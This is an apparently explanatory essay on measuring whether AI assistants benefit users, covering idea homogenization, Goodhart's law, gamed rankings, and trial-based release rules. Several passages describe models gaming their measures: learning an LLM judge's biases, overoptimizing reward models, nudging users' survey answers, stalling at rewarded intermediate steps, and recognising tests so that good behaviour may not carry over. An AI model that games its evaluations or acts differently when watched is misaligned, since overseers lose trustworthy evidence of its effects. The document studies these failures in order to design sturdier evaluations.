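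Later research mostly supports this finding. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, reviewed 28 studies and estimated that AI help lowers the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ones in all five of its datasets.

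But the loss depends on how people use the AI. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. When people thought of their own metaphor and AI suggested how to explain it, the metaphors did not become detectably more alike, though the explanations drifted towards a common style. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) describes a chatbot that asked people questions about their ideas, after which the ideas were more varied. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), stories written with plots from ten different AI personas were as varied as those written without AI.

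Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, partly disagree with Dong and Yakura. When AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, scientific hypotheses were more varied than when people worked alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. A metaphor is little more than its idea, which may be why borrowing the idea reduces variety more in metaphors than in longer texts.

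Less variety isn't always a loss. If a thousand patients ask how to take the same medicine, the answers they get should agree. The case for variety is stronger for stories, slogans and hypotheses, but these studies measured how similar the texts were, not whether the similarity harmed readers or scientists.

### Measuring variety before and after release

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a test that needs no new users. The developer collects answers to the same task from people without AI and from repeated runs of the model, then calculates the average similarity between pairs in each set, from 0 to 1:

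diversity ratio = (1 − similarity among AI answers) / (1 − similarity among human answers).

If human answers have an average similarity of 0.5 and the model's 0.6, the ratio is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A ratio of 1 or more means that the model's answers are no more alike than people's. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all fell below 1 on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Giving the model a mixture of personalities could bring the ratio closer to 1. The test is an easy way to get a warning, but it can't show how far real users will follow the model's suggestions.

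With real users, the result also depends on how many of them adopt the AI. Nguyen and colleagues write the diversity of a group in which a share *x* uses it as

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*_H + *x*²*D*_A + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*_HA.

Here *D*_H is the average difference between two pieces of work made without AI, *D*_A between two made with it, and *D*_HA between one made with AI and one made without. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7.

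| Share using AI | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of the group | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The first users add variety because their work differs from everyone else's, and the loss appears only once most people use the AI. A company that gave the assistant to a quarter of its staff and measured the variety of everyone's work would wrongly conclude that the assistant made ideas more diverse. The company should compare pairs within the AI group with pairs within the other group, then use the formula to estimate what would happen if everyone used the assistant. Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing work from separate groups, so their curves don't show how people would respond to seeing one another's ideas.

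Besides measuring the average similarity of a group's work, an evaluator can count the distinct ideas the group produces and have judges rate the best few. A company looking for one new product may care more about the best ideas than about the average one.

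## Preventing the measures from being gamed

Suppose the university announces that it will buy the study assistant that most improves students' unassisted skill and well-being. Its measures may have worked well before a purchase depended on them, but now every vendor has a reason to raise its own scores, whether or not that helps students. Goodhart's law predicts that the scores will become less informative. This can happen for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

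### Four ways a good measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Selecting on noise.* A measured score is the true benefit plus some error, so the product with the highest score has probably been lucky as well as good. Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions of its assistant. Their true effects on exam marks have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so does the error in measuring them. If both follow a bell curve, a version that scores *m* points above average is really better by

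*m* × 2² / (2² + 2²) = *m*/2

on average. The top scorer will typically be about 5.3 points above average but only about 2.6 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of failure to beat, because an evaluator can correct for the expected luck. Testing the winner again on new students also works.

The correction is less reliable when the errors are occasionally huge. Suppose one version in a thousand has a trick that doubles its score while harming students. A vendor that picks the best of ten versions will probably avoid it, but one that picks the best of 100,000 will almost certainly choose a version with the trick. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful. Harm is more likely when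 the gap is occasionally very large. Training an AI model searches through far more possibilities than comparing 20 versions does, so it is more likely to find such tricks.

A proxy can fail when training pushes a model outside the range of behavior where the proxy holds. For example, among existing tutors, those who ask more guiding questions might teach better, but a model trained to ask as many as possible could ask 40 about one problem and never confirm a correct answer. Data on existing tutors would not reveal this failure, because none of them behaves this way.

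Training a model on a measure can break the link between the measure and the benefit it is meant to track. Students who feel that they have learned something often have, because practice produces both the feeling and the skill. A model rewarded for the feeling can produce it directly, with fluent summaries and praise, while students practise less. Asking new students whether they have learned won't expose the problem, because they will feel that they have too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

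Someone whose aims differ from the evaluator's may also exploit a measure deliberately. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes between anonymous answers. That version came second, but the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

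### Doing Business and the Chicago schools

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. A draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. China's score had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital.

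The Bank later hired a law firm to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) concluded that aides to the Bank's president and its then chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured staff to improve China's position. Staff calculated that adding Hong Kong's data would lift China to 70th, but Georgieva ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then looked for figures they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries, and altered three. This raised China's score by nearly one point, enough to return it to 78th. In a statement quoted in Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, Georgieva rejected the findings about her role.

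In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan as the most improved country after staff changed the Saudi data. Azerbaijan lost credit for several reforms because a director suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data, although the team's check had confirmed most of the reforms. The director cited an unwritten rule about holding back suspect reforms. According to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*, the corrected figures put Azerbaijan among the ten most improved countries. The World Bank (2021) ended the report, calling trust in its research "vital".

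In the *Doing Business* case, the World Bank itself changed the data, and the investigators did not accuse any government of improper conduct. The Bank also sold governments advice, some of it on improving their *Doing Business* results, so it had an interest in its clients rising in the ranking. An organisation that rates chatbots and also sells vendors advice on raising their ratings would have the same conflict. China's case also shows how a ranking can magnify small changes. An evaluator can make tampering less rewarding by publishing margins of error and grouping products whose scores are too close to separate.

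In schools, the people being measured have sometimes changed the results. Chicago's school system used test scores to decide which pupils had to repeat a year and which schools to put on probation. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classrooms with unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of identical answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), they estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it happened.

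In 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classrooms. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms Jacob and Levitt suspected of cheating. They held up in randomly chosen classrooms and in those with large gains but no suspicious answers. The retest therefore exposed cheating and cleared some excellent teachers, but it could not show how much the honest teachers had narrowed their lessons to suit the test.

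National well-being statistics have mostly been neglected. No falsification comparable to that at *Doing Business* has come to light, but few budgets or careers depend on the figures. Facebook's managers likewise set aside much of the evidence from their "good for the world" surveys when acting on it reduced visits. Surveys with more at stake have been manipulated. In 2008, staff at Kingston University in London were recorded urging psychology students to give favourable answers in a national satisfaction survey, telling them that a poor result would make their degrees less valuable to employers. The fairly clean record of well-being measures is therefore weak evidence that they would resist gaming if they were used to decide which AI products sell.

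### How effort moves to what is measured

A measure can do harm even if nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

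The same reasoning applies to a vendor's engineers. Suppose a team has ten weeks of work to divide between making an assistant more accurate (*a* weeks) and making it a better teacher (*b* weeks). The university can measure accuracy but not teaching. The benefit to students is *a* × *b*, so students gain nothing if either is zero.

- With a fixed fee, the team has no reason to favour either task and will divide its time as the university asks. The benefit is 5 × 5 = 25.
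- With a bonus for accuracy, every week moved away from teaching earns the team more money for the same amount of work. Even if the bonus persuades the team to work two extra weeks, the benefit is 12 × 0 = 0.

The best contract contains no bonus when the team minds only how much it works and not what it works on, when it will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, and when the unmeasured task is essential. If the engineers cared about teaching and split the 12 weeks into eight and four, the benefit would be 32, and the bonus would have helped. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention.

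They also recommend putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. A vendor could tie the pay of engineers who prevent crashes to their results, and pay the people who design the teaching a fixed salary. Separating the tasks is harder within a single AI model, because training it for accuracy can change how it teaches.

### Optimising an incomplete list

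In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens when designers give a system an objective that includes only some of the things people value. Their example is a recommender system with four goods: advertising revenue, meaningful interactions, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, they cap the sum of the goods' squares at 100, so each good becomes harder to increase the more of it there is.

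Revenue is easy to measure, interactions and diversity are harder and more expensive, and community well-being is extremely difficult. The designers count only revenue and interactions, and tell the system to maximise their sum. The system might go through these stages, where the starting values are invented and no good can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Interactions | Diversity | Well-being | Measured score | Total value |
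|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest measured score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured score rises at every stage, but total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Someone who stopped watching at the third stage would think the measure was working perfectly.

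Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete list of goods and settles at some point, it will have driven every omitted good to its minimum. This happens because any omitted good above its minimum uses resources that could raise the measured score. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if ever larger gains in one good cannot make up for ever larger losses in another, and at least one omitted good can fall far enough.

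In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that the omitted goods may not be able to fall that far. If the recommender had started with 3 of everything, for a total of 12, finishing at 14.1 would have been an improvement. The further conditions also rule out any account of value that limits how bad things can get, even though a measure can plainly fail when there is such a limit. Neth proposes a simpler test, which is whether we now have some omitted good whose complete loss would leave us worse off than today, whatever we gained in exchange. Well-being is such a good in the table, because without it the total can never exceed 17.3, less than the 18 at the start.

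An evaluator can apply Neth's test without assigning a number to everything. The university could ask whether any gain in homework marks would make up for students losing all ability to work alone. If not, optimising homework marks will eventually do harm unless something stops it. The evaluator can't tell from the theory how soon that will happen, and the system may do a lot of good before then.

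Measuring more goods reduces the loss but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. If the designers also measured diversity, the recommender would end at 5.8 for each of the three measured goods and zero for well-being, a total of 17.3. Holding diversity and well-being at their starting levels would do better, with a total of 19.5, but someone would have to be able to tell when either one changes.

### Problems special to AI

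The text used to train language models can include test questions and their answers. A test contaminated in this way measures memory as well as ability. To check for this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems in 2024 to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well as on the originals. Evaluators should therefore test for contamination rather than infer it from a high score on an old benchmark.

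Measures of benefit are partly protected from gaming because a model cannot memorise how a student will perform in an exam taken alone. A behavioural benchmark is more exposed, because if its scenarios and criteria are public, a developer can train a model to ask for the learner's own ideas in exactly those situations.

An LLM judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own or sound confident, even if they don't teach well. If a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts and then reports scores from the same judge, the scores partly measure how well the model has learned to match the judge's biases. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this circularity. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied a similar situation by training models to raise their score from one scoring model, while a separate "gold" scorer stood in for human judgment. As training continued, the first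 score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, much like total value in the recommender table. A developer can check for this by having people, or an unrelated model, grade samples throughout training.

AI products can also influence the people who grade them. Staff at Kingston had to speak to students in a room to influence their survey answers, whereas a chatbot can tell each student how much progress they have made on the evening before a survey. This can happen without anyone at the vendor planning it, because a model trained to get good survey answers may learn to encourage them. Asking students to rate fictional people as well as themselves can reveal whether the chatbot has changed how they use the scale. A test taken without AI, or a friend's account of the student, can show whether anything besides the ratings has improved.

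In 2026 evaluations, leading models often recognised that they were probably in a test, so their good behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it helps prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Memorised answers | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Rotating tests | Leaks and narrow preparation | New questions may be easier or harder |
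| Outcomes kept out of training | Models that learn to raise the measure directly | Results arrive late |
| Independent data collection | Vendors who select or influence the answers | Expense, and access to private data |
| Random audits | Falsified results | Useless without penalties |
| Several unlike measures | Tricks that raise one score | More work, and gaps may remain |

Hidden tests conflict with the need for openness. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks come with no evidence that they measure what they are supposed to, and secrecy makes such weaknesses harder to find. A reasonable compromise is to publish some example questions, let a few independent experts inspect the rest, and release the full set when it is retired. Replacing the questions regularly makes that release possible, but if scores rise from 60 to 70 between two sets, the second set may be easier. Using a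 fifth of the questions in both sets, and keeping them secret throughout, would let the evaluator check whether it is.

A hidden test also loses value each time someone uses its results to make a choice. If a vendor can submit 20 versions and publish only the best result, it benefits from random variation in the scores, even if it never sees the questions. The evaluator should limit submissions and publish all the results.

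A vendor can optimise for an outcome without training on it, by using it to choose which version to release. Suppose a vendor trains its assistant on students' ratings and never on their exam results, but tests 50 versions and releases the one whose students did best in the exam. This optimises for the exam far more weakly than training on the results would, but the exam remains good evidence only if a new group of students takes it after the vendor has made its choice.

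Independent data collection would have removed some of the pressures on *Doing Business*. Machen and colleagues recommended regular outside audits, giving outside researchers the underlying data, and keeping rankings within the team until the report was final. They also recommended written procedures. Azerbaijan's treatment shows the need for these, because a suspicion that others were gaming the index became a reason for altering it. An evaluator needs to decide in advance what evidence justifies throwing out a result, and who decides. Independence is harder for AI products because the vendor holds the usage records, but the university can at least recruit students and run the exams itself.

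Random audits cost less than checking everything, but they deter gaming only if the penalty is large enough. If an inflated score is worth $1 million in sales and the evaluator audits one result in ten, the penalty must exceed $10 million to deter a vendor that cares only about money. That assumes the audit always detects the problem. If it detects half of all cases, the penalty must exceed $20 million. A university can't impose such a fine, but it could publish the finding and exclude the vendor from future contracts. Auditing a random group alongside the suspicious cases, as Chicago did, shows what an honest result looks like on a retest.

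Using several different kinds of measures is probably the best protection for the cost. A flattering chatbot may improve both a student's mood and self-assessment, but it is unlikely to also raise exam marks and satisfy the student's study partners. Ten questionnaires completed by the same student give much less protection than three measures from different sources, because whatever sways one answer may sway them all. Neth notes that even a set of proxies can miss something nobody can measure, and also recommends the cruder safeguard of stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse overall, then looking for a better proxy. This requires someone with the authority to stop and a way to notice slow harm.

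### Should well-being be a training target?

If evaluators can measure whether an AI improves people's lives, developers could train models to raise that measure. Anderson and colleagues argue that they should, at least in a mode that users choose. They would first use follow-up surveys only for evaluation, and use them in training once researchers have validated them. They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

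- marks for single replies that show behaviour psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement;
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out for the user;
- comparisons between whole conversations, favouring those that later left people with less regret or greater clarity.

The easily collected signals reward a means to well-being, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can lead a system to stay at that step forever. Suppose an assistant earns 100 points when a student masters a topic, plus 5 for each day of practice. Mastery takes five days, and the next topic starts a month later. Teaching well earns 5 × 5 + 100 = 125 points a month. Keeping the student practising for 30 days without mastering the topic earns 150.

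A technique called potential-based shaping, which Anderson and colleagues mention, can prevent this. In simplified form, it rewards the change in estimated progress:

extra reward = progress after − progress before.

The assistant now gets no extra points when a student practises for a month without improving, and it loses points when a student gets worse. But somebody still has to define progress correctly, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that shaping doesn't solve that problem.

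Critics also object that follow-up answers are sparse, noisy and private, and that collecting them on a large scale could become surveillance. Anderson and colleagues would collect only a small amount, from people who agree to it, and they note that engagement data also shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. Others argue that developers should leave training alone and change a product's instructions and interface. HumaneBench's results give this some support, but they also show that protection written only into the instructions is easy to remove.

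Once a model trains on people's answers about their lives, those answers are no longer independent evidence that their lives have improved. The model may have learned to help people, to lower their expectations or to persuade them to give higher scores. Anderson and colleagues want training to set explicit limits on manipulation, but such limits work only for manipulation that somebody can detect.

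A developer that refuses to train on well-being will still train the model on something else, which may be a worse measure. The thumbs-up reward in OpenAI's GPT-4o update also measured how users felt, and it was a worse measure than regret a month later. Training on delayed outcomes is therefore fairly well justified, provided that different outcomes are used to judge whether the training worked. For example, a developer could train on users' regret after a month, while an outside evaluator tests the users' unassisted skill and surveys their friends. If regret falls but the other results get worse, the developer should stop training on regret.

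Some measures are also safer to train on than others. A chatbot can raise a user's reported satisfaction through persuasion, but persuasion won't enable the user to solve an unfamiliar problem alone. Training models to improve students' unassisted performance could still narrow what students learn to what the exam covers, as tying teachers' pay to test scores can. Until trials show how models respond to such rewards, developers have good reason to begin with small rewards for outcomes that are hard to fake, and to use life satisfaction only for evaluation.

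## Using the results to decide on a release

By the time a trial ends, the vendor has a launch date to meet and the university has told students to expect an assistant, so both have reasons to explain away a bad result. They can make that harder by agreeing before data collection begins on which results will lead to which decision.

### From the claim to the decision

The vendor first states the benefit it claims, specifically enough that the results could show the claim to be false. For example, it could claim that students who have version B for a term will get higher coursework marks than students who don't, and will do at least as well on a test taken without AI. "Version B improves learning" would be too vague.

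The university then fixes its measures and minimum standards. Suppose it will accept a loss of at most 2 points out of 100 on the unassisted test. If the limit were zero, an assistant with no effect would almost never pass, because the margin of error around its result would nearly always extend below zero.

The vendor runs behavioural tests next, so that it can fix any faults they reveal before real students use version B. A good score on these tests is enough to justify a trial of version B, but not to release it.

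In the trial, the university randomly assigns its 1,200 students to version A, version B or neither, with 400 in each group. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups of *n* students is

1.96 × 15 × √(2/*n*),

or about 2.1 points. The university applies a rule that it wrote down in advance:

- If the whole range of plausible effects lies above −2, the assistant passes.
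- If the whole range lies below −2, it fails.
- If the range includes −2, the trial hasn't settled the question.

| | Estimated effect on the unassisted test | Range with 400 students per group | Range with 30 students per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | −10 | −12.1 to −7.9: fails | −17.6 to −2.4: fails |
| Version B | +5 | 2.9 to 7.1: passes | −2.6 to 12.6: unsettled |

Version A fails because it would leave the average student less able, even though it raised scores on assisted work by 25 points. The vendor might object that A suits students like Ben, who only need the credit. The university could later offer A as an option to students who have seen their own unassisted scores, but for now it is choosing one assistant for everybody.

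The university releases version B in stages. The following autumn, it gives version B to a random 600 of the 1,200 new students, and the rest serve as a holdout group until spring. This shows whether the trial's result holds for new students and for a product the vendor keeps updating. The university publishes which results would change its plans.

| Result during the release | Response |
|---|---|
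| B's users trail the holdout on an unassisted quiz, and the whole range lies below −2 | The university withdraws B |
| B's users trail by more than 2 points, but the range includes −2 | The university stops expanding access and tests more students |
| An update makes B give full solutions to simulated students more often | The vendor reverses the update |
| A student comes to serious harm that B may have contributed to | The university suspends B that day, and an outsider investigates |
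| Students use B less than expected, but their unassisted scores hold up | B stays, and the university asks students why |

Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. If three quizzes each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Using a stricter threshold of 1.7% for each quiz brings that chance back to about 5%.

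Somebody also needs the authority to act on these results without waiting for complaints. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because users could see what was wrong with it, but students who are slowly losing a skill may not notice.

### When the trial is too small to tell

With only 30 students per group, the university could still reject version A because its harm is so large, but it could not clear version B for release. Teams often treat "no significant difference" as a pass, which would be a serious mistake here because about three in four trials of this size would show no statistically significant effect even if the assistant lowered scores by 5 points.

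The more an assistant helps students, the fewer students a trial needs to clear it for release. For an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 2 points, a trial needs about 72 students per group if the true effect is a gain of 5 points, but about 880 if there is no effect. The university could reach the larger number by pooling its results with those of other universities.

If version B really adds 5 points, waiting a year for a clearer result deprives 1,200 students of that gain. But if the university releases B to everyone, it loses the comparison group that could show whether B works. Giving B to a random half of the next year's students is a reasonable compromise when the possible harm is modest and reversible, as a few lost marks are. For a companion chatbot that might worsen suicidal thoughts, an unsettled result is a reason not to expand access at all.

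### What governments did with well-being measures

New Zealand tried to bring well-being into decisions at a much larger scale. In its 2019 Wellbeing Budget, the government directed all new funding to five priorities, including child poverty and mental health. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, this forced ministers to work together and fit their proposals to the new criteria, while core spending on schools, hospitals and roads went through the usual process.

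A 2020 law then required the finance minister to state well-being objectives and explain how they had guided the budget, and required the Treasury to report on the country's well-being every four years. *Delivering Wellbeing*, by the think tank The New Zealand Initiative, had already criticised the first budget for committing $1.9 billion to mental health with little detail on how to find out which programmes worked. After four such budgets, The Conversation's *Australia's wellbeing budget* found it too early to say what they had achieved, since problems like child poverty change slowly.

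New Zealand produced five well-being budgets before a new coalition government turned to fiscal restraint in 2024. That year the finance minister met the legal requirement by declaring that the government's general policy goals were also its well-being objectives. The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) recommended repealing the well-being requirements, citing a 2024 assessment by Derek Gill that well-being budgeting had made no "appreciable practical difference" to major budget decisions, with a few exceptions among small programmes. The Treasury also considered making the objectives specific enough to hold governments to account, but thought a stricter law would restrict future governments and be less likely to last. The *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* repealed the requirements from 1 July 2026.

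Gill's verdict is one expert's judgment, and nobody knows what those budgets would have contained without the policy. There is also some evidence that the policy had influence. In a statement published by Scoop, the country's Auditor-General called the Treasury's first well-being report a significant achievement that had informed the budget process. But the law never specified a result that would require a minister to change anything. Similarly, a vendor that publishes principles about user well-being without naming a result that would stop a release remains free to release regardless of the results.

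A less visible New Zealand reform has lasted longer. Since 2015 the Treasury has used a spreadsheet called CBAx, which gives departments standard values for nearly 300 policy effects, including changes in life satisfaction. Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) reports that the analysis behind budget proposals improved, mainly because departments had to think more systematically rather than because they put prices on effects. Filling in the same form for every proposal makes it harder to leave out the comparison with doing nothing, though better analysis doesn't guarantee better decisions.

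The UK has put well-being into its guidance without requiring departments to put a monetary value on it. Sources disagree about how widely departments do this. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* calls the method widely applied, whereas Carnegie UK says its use is uneven and in many areas still experimental. The OECD's main example is an estimate that raising life satisfaction in the least satisfied quarter of places to the national average would be worth £57–92 billion. The example shows officials using the method to describe a problem, but it doesn't identify a spending decision that the method changed. LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision-making* (2024) adds that some departments find the method harder to use than others do. Health officials already have a similar measure, and business officials struggle to trace a research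 subsidy to anybody's life satisfaction.

The UK government's general rules for appraisal are useful to AI evaluators. Officials must drop any option that fails to meet a proposal's objectives, however cheap it is, and must keep "business as usual" on the shortlist for comparison. They also adjust for over-optimistic forecasts and calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worth the money. If version B costs £24 a student and the university would pay £10 a student for each extra point on the unassisted test, the switching value is a gain of 2.4 points. The low end of B's range in the full trial is 2.9, so the purchase looks sound on that measure, but in the smaller trial the range extends well below 2.4.

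Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari conclude that national statistical offices can assemble many of the indicators that go beyond GDP. The greatest challenge, they conclude, is changing institutions so that finance ministries use these indicators in investment decisions.

### What AI developers promise and what they publish

AI developers have made commitments about user well-being and published some research on it, but they seldom connect the two. OpenAI, for instance, has committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour. For outsiders to check this, the company would have to publish the measures it used for each launch, the level that would have blocked the release, and the results.

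The published results are mostly research papers. OpenAI worked with MIT on the 28-day trial of ChatGPT, Anthropic supplied the 1.5 million conversations in the study of disempowerment, and Google DeepMind ran the five-day trial of personalised advice. Some of the findings are unflattering to the companies. But none of the three papers sets a minimum standard that a new model's effect on users' lives must meet before release, and none follows people for a year.

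In 2020, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. Developers who follow it identify the people affected, choose indicators in areas such as health, work and life satisfaction, collect data and revise the system as they learn. It is voluntary, and developers decide which results are good enough, so a company could follow every step and still release version A.

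ImpactBench offers the public a simpler summary, an "AI Nutrition Label" that grades how well a model avoids each category of harmful behaviour and promotes each category of beneficial behaviour. A parent can compare two models side by side, then trace any grade back to the conversations behind it. But MIT Media Lab acknowledges that the grades do not directly measure effects on users. A label for the study assistant would be more useful with an extra line: "After one term, students who used this assistant scored 5 points higher on an unassisted test than students who did not (800 students compared)."

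The law requires less than either. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably wouldn't apply to a study assistant that only discusses statistics. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and, by default, must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports may contain only the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services and a description of its protocols.

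A count of referrals is little evidence of how users are faring. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the operator detects distress better, or because the product has more users. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to count how often a chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide and to undergo regular independent audits. The final law dropped both requirements. It does let people injured by a violation sue, and those lawsuits could reveal some evidence about outcomes, one case at a time.

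### Who measures, who pays and who sees the data

The vendor should pay for the behavioural tests, since it needs them to improve its product. It shouldn't choose who runs the trial, because it benefits from a favourable result. Vendors could instead pay into a fund that an independent body uses to appoint evaluators, or buyers could share the cost. If a trial costs £50,000, a university that spends £28,800 on the licence won't commission it alone, but ten universities could pay £5,000 each.

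Independent measurement also needs lasting funding. What Works Wellbeing, the centre that published *HMT Green Book Appraisal Guidance*, helped British officials use evidence on well-being from 2014 until it closed in 2024. The New Zealand Initiative noted that the first Wellbeing Budget froze funding for the national statistics office, even though the government expected many more people to use the office's data. Philanthropy can fill some gaps, but the money may come from the industry under study. ImpactBench, for example, receives support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. That support doesn't show that the results are biased, but it is a good reason to publish the transcripts, as ImpactBench does.

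The university can estimate version B's average effect without reading any conversations. It needs only a list of who had access and everybody's test scores. To learn why B worked or failed, it also needs usage records, but counts of hints, attempts and solutions may be enough. An independent body could match these counts to test scores using code numbers, so that the vendor never sees the scores and lecturers never see what students typed. Transcripts reveal far more, so evaluators should use them only with consent and delete them on a fixed date.

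Following people for years requires stronger safeguards, because someone must keep a link between each user and their later records. New Zealand has shown that this is possible for public services. Ortynsky, Farag and Mou (2025), in *Factors facilitating the adoption of wellbeing budgets in New Zealand*, interviewed 22 people, most of them involved in or close to the reform. Some credited a national research dataset that follows individuals across services with helping the reform. Linking chatbot use to such a dataset would let researchers answer questions that no vendor can answer alone, but a leak would expose far more than exam results. That risk is hard to justify for a homework tool, but easier for a product that millions of lonely people use every night.

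### When people use the better version less

Students may well prefer version A, which does their homework. Suppose that students who stay with version B gain 5 points on the unassisted test, and that a share *s* abandon it for a chatbot that works like A and lose 10. The average effect is

5(1 − *s*) − 10*s* = 5 − 15*s*,

so the whole benefit disappears if a third of the students leave. If 20% leave, the average gain is 2 points. A friendlier version that taught slightly less well, with a gain of 4 points, but lost only 10% of students would average 2.6. Use therefore matters to benefit, and the university should judge B by the results of everyone who had access to it, including those who gave up.

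If the vendor charges by the message, it earns less from version B even when students are better off. The university can remove this incentive against version B by paying a fixed fee for each enrolled student, but most users of general chatbots have no such buyer acting for them. Facebook put visits first when it weakened its demotion of harmful posts. MIT Media Lab reports that in ImpactBench's stress tests, models avoided trying to prolong emotionally oriented conversations in only 1.7% of cases.

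A company that accepts lower use to benefit its users may lose them to a rival that doesn't. Publishing outcomes helps when buyers, such as universities, can compare them. Where users choose for themselves and can't see the long-term effects, a rule for every company would help more. It could require large developers to keep a holdout group for major changes and let an independent body publish the results, including those for versions the company chose not to release because people used them less.
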